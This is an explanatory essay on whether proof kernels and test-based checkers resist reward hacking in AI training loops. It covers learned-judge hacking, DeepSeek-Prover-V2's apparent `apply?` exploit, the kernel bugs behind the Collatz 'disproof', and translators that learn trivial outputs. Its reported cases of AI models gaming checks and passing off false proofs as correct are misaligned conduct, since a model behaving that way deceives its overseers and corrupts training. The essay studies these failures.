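Most checkers in use are less exact than a proof kernel, and their defenders claim less for them. A program that compares two numbers gives the same verdict however confident, long or polite an answer is, whereas a learned judge may score an answer higher for those features. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, describes Lean's checker as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless", and that description largely fits a simple test script too, though the script has none of Lean's logical guarantees.

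DeepSeek gave this sort of reason in 2025 for training R1 on rule-based rewards. Guo and colleagues found learned reward models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and noted that retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the whole process. They still used learned rewards for qualities such as helpfulness, which no simple rule can score. But they limited these rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use led to reward hacking. This is a practical judgement from a team with much to lose if it was wrong, rather than a controlled comparison.

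*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) provides a closer comparison, using small language models trained on mathematics problems. When the reward was a learned judge's combined scores for individual reasoning steps, those scores rose, but the share of answers that passed the answer-checking program stayed flat. The judge was also less reliable on harder problems, where it gave many correct solutions low scores.

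This version is weak because it treats persuasion as the main danger. Reddy M and Karmakar asked a language model to write Python programs that would fool an AI judge into scoring them too highly. It failed, mostly because the supposedly deceptive code turned out to be correct. They then took 32 attempts at each problem that were not meant to deceive, and looked for the one the judge overrated most. On average, that attempt's score exceeded its true reward by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they used the true rewards to find these attempts, the figure shows how large the errors among honest attempts can be, and a loop that uses only the judge's scores would not always pick them. Still, the search found these errors without any attempt being written to persuade the judge.

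Selection works just as well on a checker that cannot be flattered. The sorting program that always returns 1, 2, 3 still passes its single test. Immunity to flattery therefore removes one large family of errors from D but leaves the rest. Better learned judges can also avoid some of the errors that make them easy to fool. In the same experiments, a stronger AI judge held up significantly better under selection than a weaker one. It remains unproved that a typical test suite has so few reachable errors that training finds correct answers first.

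### Fixing errors faster than the loop exploits them

The remaining version of the argument is that training loops will find errors in a checker, but the checker can have faults indefinitely as long as repairs remove accepted errors faster than training adds them. Suppose wrong answers that the checker accepts make up 1% of a model's answers, and each round training multiplies that share by 1.5 and repairs to the checker then remove half of it. The share shrinks by a quarter each round and is below 0.06% after ten rounds. If the repairs remove only a fifth, the share grows by 20% a round and passes 6% in the same time. In this simple model, the share shrinks whenever repairs remove more than a third of it each round, though real errors will not grow at such a steady rate.

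Reddy M and Karmakar tested a version of this race with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it four times for 400 steps on short Python problems, each time with a different reward. One run used a simple learned reward model that never changed. Two others updated that reward model every 25 steps on a tenth of the recent answers, labeled by an AI judge in one run and by the problems' unit tests in the other. The last run used the test results directly as the reward. In every run, they recorded the test results for each answer and treated them as the truth.

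| Reward | Final reward score | Final test result | Best test result during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Learned model, updated from an AI judge | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Learned model, updated from test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

Without updates from real test results, the model ended up writing very short, useless programs that the reward model scored highly. The updates prevented most of that damage and required tests on only about a tenth as many answers as the last run, but a gap of 0.13 between reward and truth remained at the end.

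In the last row, the reward matches the truth by definition, yet performance ended well below its best stretch. An exact reward rules out a gap between score and goal, but it does not make training stable. Each reward was tested in a single run on one small model, so the size of any of these effects is uncertain.

Repairs also need a source of truth better than the measure being repaired. Here the unit tests corrected a learned guess. When the measure is itself a set of tests, the corrections must come from another source, such as human reviewers or formal proofs, which are slower and more expensive. The people making the repairs must also notice when they are falling behind. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted that the errors they measured at each update would rise and fall with the reward hacking, and so would warn of it. In this run the two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation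 of 0.06. The updates helped, but nobody could have told from the errors when they were needed most. Whether repairs can keep up with a much more capable system is still an open question.

### The ceiling view

Some people who accept the equality argument still doubt that it promises much. They agree that an exact checker prevents corruption, but argue that the loop can only learn what the checker can score. Reddy M and Karmakar rate formal kernels as sound and robust under optimisation, but note that kernels cover only domains that people can formalise. A kernel cannot decide, for example, whether a drug target is promising.

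The ceiling can also appear inside a domain that the checker covers completely. RLVR often works by sampling a group of answers to the same question and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same verdict, there is nothing to reinforce. Agrawal and colleagues give the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that an answer is correct and G is the size of the group. With eight answers, this happens less than 1% of the time when p is 50%, but about 92% of the time when p is 1%. The problems the model most needs to learn from therefore usually contribute nothing to its training.

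In their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters initially produced no correct answers to 45.6% of the problems in one training set, and one pass of training reduced that share only to 39.9%. On a harder set, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2%. The reductions were small because the checker had no correct answers to distinguish from incorrect ones on these problems, not because it made errors.

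There are ways around such a ceiling, but each gives up some of the checker's protection. Agrawal and colleagues add a learned judge of reasoning steps, but only for questions where every sampled answer has failed. This raised average accuracy by about 20% for their smaller model and 12% for a larger one, but it reintroduced a fallible measure. AlphaProof keeps the exact checker and changes the tasks instead, practicing on variations of a problem. Lean can verify the proof of a variation, but not whether the variation was worth proving.

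The ceiling view leaves open how high the ceiling is. In chess the ceiling is perfect play, and AlphaZero surpassed every human player while still well short of it. Mathematics has no last theorem, so a loop with a steady supply of statements at the right difficulty might keep improving for a very long time. Whether a loop can supply those statements itself is a separate question from whether its checker is exact, and the equality argument has no bearing on it.

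## Whether proof checkers can be fooled

The case for formal checkers depends on a checker such as Lean being close to exact. Since 2025, people and AI systems have repeatedly got Lean, or the programs around it, to accept proofs of false statements. Some of the faults were in the kernel, and others were in software that few users would consider part of the checker.

### How Lean accepts a proof

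A human or AI author writes source text containing a statement and a proof. The proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction". Lean's elaborator runs the tactics, fills in whatever the author left implicit, and produces a proof term, which is a complete proof in Lean's underlying logic.

In that logic, a statement is a type, like "whole number" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair made of a proof of P and a proof of Q. So a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. The kernel checks that the function has the stated type and, if it does, adds the theorem to its environment, the list of everything it has accepted so far.

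In the last stage, a program outside Lean, called the harness, runs Lean on the text, reads the output and reports success or failure. The training reward depends on this report, which may differ from the kernel's result.

Users don't have to trust the tactics, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof term they produce. But the elaborator also determines what the statement means. One Lean user showed this by redefining the square-root notation inside a file so that "2 = √2" meant 2 = 2. Lean accepted the proof, but a stricter tool rejected it because it compared the theorem with a separate copy of the intended statement.

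The kernel also accepts axioms without proof, and any file can add more to Lean's three standard ones. If someone declares a false axiom, the kernel will accept whatever follows from it. For example, Lean turns `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof, into an axiom that can prove anything. Someone can detect this by running a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem.

The tactic `native_decide` adds less obviously to what people must trust. Some proofs depend on a long calculation, which the kernel does slowly. The tactic compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the result as a new axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the calculation. People must then trust Lean's compiler as well. They must also trust that every faster substitute for a library definition behaves like the original, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains.

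The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 used the `native_decide` tactic, and the kernel was not at fault. The tactic added a fourth entry to the theorem's list of axioms, so a harness that allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

The Lean Language Reference separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. It then describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

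| Check | What it adds | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lean builds the file without errors or warnings | Catches unfinished proofs and faulty tactics in the theorem itself | The imported libraries and their axioms |
| List the axioms | Catches placeholders and extra axioms anywhere the theorem depends on | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| Replay the stored proofs through the kernel | Catches theorems that some piece of code slipped past the kernel | The format of the stored files, and that no imported code changed the statement's meaning |
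| Run comparator, a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox and checks it against a trusted copy of the statement, with an external checker as well | Catches deliberate attacks, and bugs that affect only one checker | Lean's logic, comparator, the sandbox, the trusted statement, and that no proof can fool every checker at once |

### An exploit that came out of training

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, in April 2025. Its training included reinforcement learning on whether the proofs passed Lean's checker. DeepSeek reported that the model solved 49 of the 657 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formalised university competition problems, far more than earlier systems had. Within a day, Lean users noticed that two proofs in the appendix of DeepSeek's paper proved nothing. They worked out why in a public thread, *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025).

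Both proofs used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. If no lemma finishes the job, the tactic prints suggestions and closes the gap with `sorry`, which normally makes Lean print a warning. In versions up to 4.12, if the proof also contained a certain kind of expression, Lean's front end suppressed the warning and any later errors. It also failed to add the theorem to the environment, so the proof skipped the usual kernel check. DeepSeek was using version 4.9 with a harness that apparently looked for errors and warnings, and it counted the proofs as correct because it found none.

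Lean users found three such proofs. The two in the appendix came from a small, 7-billion-parameter version of the model, and the third was a solution to a problem in miniF2F, an older benchmark. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025), Rute considered which checks would have caught them. Listing the axioms would have worked, but only because Lean would have reported an error that the theorem did not exist. Building the file would not have exposed the problem, nor would replaying stored proofs, because Lean had stored nothing to replay.

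The bug hardly changed DeepSeek's results. George Tsoukalas, who checks entries for PutnamBench, ran a stricter tool on all 49 submitted proofs, and every one passed. He lowered the score to 47 because of a different kind of error: two of the formal statements were wrong. In its revised paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the small model had used the exploit and said that the large one, with 671 billion parameters, had not. But participants in Jiang's thread noticed that the miniF2F proof had disappeared from the published files and that the large model's count for that group of problems had dropped from 18 to 17, which suggests that the large model had used the exploit at least once.

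The small model seems to have learned the trick through training. DeepSeek's first paper presented the odd expression as a newly discovered skill peculiar to the small model. One Lean user replied that the skill consisted of exploiting a bug in the proving environment. A developer of the previous version, which used the same sort of check, said he had never seen `apply?` in its proofs. Confirming that reinforcement spread the trick would require counts of how often it appeared at different stages of training.

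If the `apply?` trick did spread, the model still did not use it for every proof. Rute was surprised that the model did not use it more, since it could have "solved" everything. Another user guessed that DeepSeek had stopped training before the trick could spread that far.

### Deliberate searches

In 2026, people began using AI models to look for bugs in the kernels. They usually look for a proof of False, a statement that is never true, because any statement can be proved from it. In March, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for such proofs in two proof assistants. He found seven in Rocq (formerly Coq) and none in Lean's official kernel.

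This fitted the two systems' reputations. Rocq's kernel has many interacting features, and reports of unsoundness in it appeared periodically. Mario Carneiro, who studies the theory behind Lean, says this encouraged Lean's designers to aim for a simpler kernel. They advertised its simple foundations and multiple external checkers as reasons Lean would avoid the same trouble. But Lean 4 later added features that the existing soundness proof did not cover. One researcher's failure to find a bug with one model was also weak evidence that there were none.

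By July there was stronger evidence that Lean had such bugs. On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* plays down the danger. To exploit the bug, an attacker had to run code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already get a false proof accepted in more direct ways. The bug did not affect comparator.

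### The Collatz "disproof"

The next bug did affect comparator. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. From 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders. The official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, which showed that the kernel was at fault. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

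Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean lets people define a type of data in terms of itself, with one type nested inside another. The kernel translates such definitions into a simpler form before checking them. The translation dropped any parameter that a definition never used, so the kernel never checked what the author had put there. De Moura describes this as an error in the program, not in the theory behind Lean.

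Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug that made it fail to verify the name of a type in one kind of expression. The skipped part contained that kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported the bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar's disproof had passed a week-old copy without the fix.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that models had become good enough to find such bugs. De Moura does not say whether Kumar had asked the model for an exploit or for an honest attempt at the conjecture. If it was an honest attempt, the model found a way to cheat two checkers while looking for a proof, which would be more worrying for training loops than finding an exploit on request.

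Openwall (2026), a computer security site, quotes de Moura as saying that this "is going to keep happening" because AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs". By 1 August, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The developers fixed those too, and on 24 August they published a second postmortem, about a wider bug hunt. The Lean Language Reference says that some of the bugs fixed in the next release could also have fooled comparator, unless the user had run a checker such as nanoda alongside it.

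### Are independent checkers worth their cost?

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Independent checking requires storing a copy of every proof, which uses a lot of memory. Paulson suggested that this was a heavy burden for a backup that can fail too.

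Paulson prefers an older design, in which only a small set of trusted functions can create a theorem. The programming language enforces this, so the system does not need to store proofs. He would also make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has recursive types built in, whereas Isabelle constructs them from more basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot make the logic inconsistent. Paulson calls this "honest toil", and he is not sure why systems like Lean cannot do the same. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

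Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every one of the bugs Selsam found. He was not replying to Paulson by name, but his report is the best evidence against Paulson's objection, because it shows that the second checker would have stopped a proof that relied on any one of those bugs. Paulson had asked for stricter evidence, though. He wanted a case where the second checker was the first to reveal a problem, and here the AI search found the bugs before nanoda caught them. The searches also looked for faults in Lean's kernel, while an attacker who knew that nanoda would check the proof too would look for faults in both.

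Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel has held up better. Every fault de Moura describes in detail was in code for features Paulson would keep out of a kernel, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels.

### Two checkers and the problem of independence

Suppose that one false proof in 1,000 gets past Lean's kernel and one in 1,000 gets past nanoda. If these events are independent, one in a million gets past both. A second program therefore helps a lot, but if a search tried ten million false proofs, about ten would still get past both on average.

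If the two checkers' errors are not independent, the chance that a false proof passes both is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(A) is the chance that it passes the first checker and P(B | A) is the chance that it passes the second after passing the first. If P(A) is one in 1,000 and P(B | A) is one in ten, one false proof in 10,000 gets past both checkers, a hundred times as many as if P(B | A) were also one in 1,000.

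The two bugs in the Collatz case were unrelated, so the programmers may well have made them independently. But a single proof exploited both bugs, so its chances of passing the two checkers were not independent. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that the kernel bug made this possible. The kernel did not check one part of the proof, so an attacker could fill that part with whatever would fool another checker.

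When an optimiser can target both checkers, it makes more sense to estimate the chance that each has a usable bug at all. If that chance is 20% for each checker, independently, then both have one 4% of the time. With five checkers, the chance that all of them have one falls to about 0.03%. These figures already assume that the search finds every bug and can combine them in one proof, so more searching cannot raise them.

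The calculation still assumes that the programmers made their mistakes independently, which is false when checkers share code. Lean4lean, another kernel for Lean, copied its handling of these types from the official kernel and had the same bug, so adding it as a third checker would not have stopped the Collatz proof. The calculation also assumes that people keep their checkers up to date. The current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

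### Verified kernels

In October 2026, Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, including one backed by a mathematical proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura announced a command that rechecks a project in a sandbox, with an option to run four kernels in addition to the official one. Others have written kernels too. By mid-November, the Lean Kernel Arena, which tests kernels against one another, listed entries in C++, Rust, Haskell, C#, Lean and assembly language.

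One of the four, con-leche, is written in Lean and comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner. "Consistent" here means that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they all hold in some model in set theory. False holds in no model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. The proof covers every possible input, so it rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, which repairing bugs one at a time can never do.

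The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, which few mathematicians seriously doubt. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency.

Relying on the consistency proof is also circular, because the official Lean kernel checked it. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a false proof through. Other kernels can recheck the proof, which makes this less likely but not impossible.

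The proof is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiled version of it. A mistake in Lean's compiler or runtime (the supporting code that manages memory and handles very large numbers) could change what the program does. In *who watches the watchers* (April 2026), kirancodes described one such mistake, a memory bug in Lean's runtime.

To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug, so a proof that passes both kernels is much less likely to have passed because of a compiler bug. The two kernels share an algorithm, but the consistency proof covers that algorithm. Independence is therefore a more reasonable assumption here than it was for Lean's kernel and nanoda, although con-leche and con-ron still share hardware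 and an operating system.

Con-leche also checks the whole of Mathlib with about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, finishing in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to very large proofs, such as one project of more than 50 million lines and proposed libraries of over a billion.

### Repairs

A kernel is a fixed program with a limited number of bugs, and its developers can repair each one for good. Anyone can then recheck old proofs with the repaired version to see which fail. A learned judge can't be repaired this way, because retraining it to remove one error may introduce others. Lean's kernel will keep changing, and new code may bring new bugs, but Breitner is updating con-leche's proof alongside the changes so that new bugs are less likely to go unnoticed.

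Experts examine a claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture within days because the result would be sensational, but nobody would examine a false lemma among millions of training attempts. If the loop has already rewarded proofs that exploit a kernel bug, fixing the bug stops further rewards but does not undo what the model has learned. The model would need to be retrained, or trained further until it stops using the exploit.

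### Exploits in training and in deliberate search

Only one of the flaws described here, the `apply?` bug, clearly came out of a training run, and it never involved the kernel. Hulin, Selsam and Stérin were deliberately looking for bugs, and the Collatz proof is hard to classify. So there is good evidence that AI models can break a proof kernel when asked to, but much less that ordinary training leads them to do it.

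Much of the difference is probably due to how easily a model can produce each exploit by chance. Suppose a model writes a particular exploit once in every 10,000 attempts. Over a million attempts, the loop will reward it about a hundred times, even before reinforcement makes it more common. If the rate is one in ten billion, the same run has about a one in 10,000 chance of producing the exploit. `apply?` is an everyday tactic, so it was probably closer to the first case. A model can reach the kernel bugs that de Moura describes only by writing code that sends the kernel an unusual definition directly, which is seldom useful in an ordinary proof.

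That protection will weaken as models improve. A prover that can read and reason about the kernel's source code might search for bugs during training without anyone asking, and the loop would reward it for succeeding. A commenter in Rute's thread similarly argued in 2025 that any model trained this way will use an exploit once it finds one, because the exploit earns the same reward as a correct proof. He advised laboratories to put the safest available checker inside the training loop from the start, even if it slows training, because fixing the problem after a long run costs more. By de Moura's figures for Mathlib, a verified kernel need not be slower than the official one, although the sandbox and the comparison with a trusted statement still add some overhead.

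## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a kernel with no bugs certifies only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Someone has to write that statement, and they can get it wrong. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. This line of Lean looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

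In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof, but it still accepts the statement as well-formed because at that stage it checks only syntax and types.

A false statement like this one mostly wastes effort. A true statement that is easier than the intended one is more dangerous to a self-improvement loop, because the system can prove it and be rewarded without solving the intended problem. The proof is then an accepted error, even though the kernel checked it correctly.

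### How statements go wrong

Buzzard's line omits the hypothesis that a, b and c are positive. A theorem that lacks a hypothesis claims more than it should, so it may be false, but it can also stay true. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe a textbook exercise on linear maps whose Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the result holds in any dimension given the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the omission only made the theorem more general.

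Hypotheses can also contradict one another. The theorem is then vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies its conditions, so any conclusion follows. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, involved a sequence whose smallest period was N, and an early Lean version assumed that no number below N was a period. That assumption could never hold, because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged and zero therefore counts as a period. A prover could solve the problem with a trivial proof that used no combinatorics.

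A formal translation of a two-part question can omit one part. Suppose the original asks for a proof that x² + 1 ≥ 2x and for the values of x that make the two sides equal. If the Lean version contains only the inequality, a prover can prove it without finding those values. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a translation with this fault.

Lean's conventions cause errors that are harder to notice. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, and 2 − 3 = 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0, as does the real square root of −1. These conventions are consistent, and experienced users know them, but they change what some ordinary-looking statements mean. For example, "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is false for Lean's natural numbers, because 2 − 3 = 0 but 2 ≠ 3.

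Sometimes the original problem is wrong. A problem in ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with its prover, gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, but with two variables swapped. The pair x = 0, y = 1 solves the equation but does not fit the formula, so even a perfect translation of the problem would be false.

### The 2026 benchmark audit

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five benchmarks for Lean provers and in other groups' modified copies, or forks, of them. The 13 versions contain about 10,000 problems. Their programs flag suspicious patterns. For instance, if a statement contains a division, the program tries to prove that the denominator cannot be zero, and reports a finding if it can't. The programs reported 4,833 findings. For 398 of them, they also certified that something was wrong, for example by giving a counterexample.

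The 4,833 warnings across 10,000 problems do not mean that nearly half of the problems are faulty. Seven of the 13 versions are of a single benchmark, miniF2F, so the same fault can be counted several times, and one problem can set off several warnings. Many warnings are false alarms, because the problem rules out zero somewhere the program did not recognise. A language model that reviewed the ProverBench warnings dismissed 35% of them.

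The 398 certified issues are firmer evidence, but 199 of them concern axioms in ProverBench, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything. The true number of faults could also be higher than the programs report, because they cannot detect a statement that is true and well behaved but different from the intended one.

The faults distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with certified faults and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were impossible, but after the corrections one solved three and the other two. In a separate comparison, the provers' scores fell on a version of the ProofNet benchmark in which people had repaired statements that were too weak.

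Impossible and trivially easy problems can hide each other's effect on a benchmark score. Suppose a benchmark has 90 sound problems, five impossible ones and five trivially easy ones. A prover that solves 60 of the sound problems and all the easy ones scores 65%, close to its true rate of 67%. That may be accurate enough for a benchmark, but in training, the prover would still be rewarded on the easy problems for work that nobody wanted.

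Provers can also expose a mismatch by exploiting it. Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the Lean version of problem 124 from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had noticed until then that the Lean statement was weaker than the question Erdős had intended.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. An unreleased model had produced most of them by one fixed procedure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results without a Lean formalisation. Within days, the authors had retracted or amended several papers, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in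 shock* (2026).

Buzzard wrote his post a month later to explain what people can conclude when a proof "is checked in Lean". He recommends a series of tests for AI-generated code, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Someone also has to compile the code, which can be hard. When Anthropic asked him to look at its Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

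According to Buzzard, 290 of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard still considers an impressive result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and he suspects that it published before some of the formalisations were complete.

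The 38 cases are therefore not examples of a system fooling its checker, but they show how a careless measure could go wrong. If a loop had rewarded every paper that came with Lean code that compiled, about 13% of those rewards would have gone to papers whose main theorem Lean had never checked.

However, all three retractions that Buzzard mentions were among the papers without Lean code. This is weak evidence for formal checking. About 60% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so three retractions falling at random would all have been in that group 21% of the time. Buzzard also attributes all three to a sign error. If it was the same error each time, they are closer to one observation than to three.

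Buzzard says he has no reason to expect the remaining Lean code to fail his tests. For many of the papers, though, nobody had yet run all the tests.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

A Lean expert can immediately spot the problem in Buzzard's false version of Fermat's theorem. The Riemann Hypothesis was also a favourable case, because experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of it. Other statements use concepts that Mathlib does not yet define. One proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

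The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that give the theorem its meaning are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. They include most of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which do not belong to any of the infinite families on the list. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

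That sounds circular, but it has some merit. If a mistake in a definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would not have accepted a proof. But the proof does not protect against a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial.

The comparator tool checks a proof against a trusted copy of the statement, so it cannot detect an error in that copy. Some researchers have publicly bet, in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager*, that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Either a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean would count as the flaw.

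A formal proof can also be correct but establish less than its announcement suggests. In October 2026, OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, and that this was part of a Clay Millennium Prize problem. After the Lean code came out, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official problem description excludes that form unless the solver also establishes further properties. Woit is a harsh critic of the announcement, but his objection does not depend on any fault in the Lean proof.

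### A correct theorem with a different proof

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its Lean proof may not follow the written proof that came with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that their arguments differ in places. For example, one estimate in OpenAI's paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five because it uses a different infinite series.

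Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

A simpler example shows why this matters for training. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for a Lean version that would compile, and the model returned a correct proof with the right factors.

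That helps if the aim is to find out whether the theorem is true. But suppose a loop trained a model to write proofs in English and rewarded each proof that another model could turn into working Lean. A wrong proof would earn full reward if the translator repaired it. As the translator got better at repairing mistakes, its success would become weaker evidence that the original proof was correct.

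### Loops that translate their own problems

People can check a few hundred formal statements by hand, but AlphaProof trained on millions. At that scale, a model has to translate the problems into Lean, a task known as autoformalisation. If the self-improvement loop also trains the translator, the reward will affect which kinds of mismatch between the problems and their formal statements become more common.

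*FormaRL* (2025) reports that a model rewarded only for translations that compile soon learns to give the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. When the reward came only from a language model that judged whether the translation was consistent with the original, the translator learned to copy English text from the problem into its answer. When the reward required both compilation and consistency, a manual review found no evidence of reward hacking.

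Rewarding translations that a prover can prove can favor inaccurate ones, because dropping half of a question makes it easier to prove and contradictory hypotheses make it trivial. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) reports that a prover could prove 4,940 of its model's translations of 10,000 problems, compared with 4,549 from a rival translator. The model's translations may have been more accurate, or just easier to prove. In a separate, more informative test, the model's average score for producing statements equivalent to reference translations rose from 0.258 to 0.303 over 450 training steps. The training reward rose along with this score in that run, although most translations still failed the test.

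A prover that trains on a fixed set of flawed translations is at less risk than a translator that learns to produce them, because the prover can still learn from valid proofs of unintended theorems. Problems with contradictory hypotheses are probably an exception, because they could teach the prover to look for contradictions before trying to solve anything.

Several checks can catch mismatches before they do harm, but each has a blind spot:

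| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a proof of the negation | False statements, such as Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem | True statements that are easier than intended, including vacuous ones |
| Try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses | Vacuous theorems | Dropped parts of a question |
| Translate the Lean back into English and compare it with the original | Missing conditions or conclusions | Lean's conventions, since "a minus b" looks normal in English |
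| Ask a language model whether the two versions match | Many visible omissions | Subtle changes of meaning, and anything the model misunderstands |

The first two checks produce proofs that the kernel can verify, so a positive result is reliable, but a failed search proves nothing. Back-translation needs its own check, because the second translation may also be unfaithful. Bastounis and colleagues argue that this is the original problem in reverse. They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Their claim is about the worst case and doesn't establish how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary textbook theorem.

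### Measuring fidelity

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully an agent based on GPT-5.2 could translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent had tools for drafting, searching and reading Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded each translation for faithfulness. Only 57.7% of the statements had a translation that compiled and scored at least nine out of ten from both.

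Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the grading, and judged 54 to be real mismatches and 13 to be faithful. An expert also checked a sample of 70 that had passed and agreed that 67 were faithful. These figures suggest that roughly 70% of the translations that compiled were faithful.

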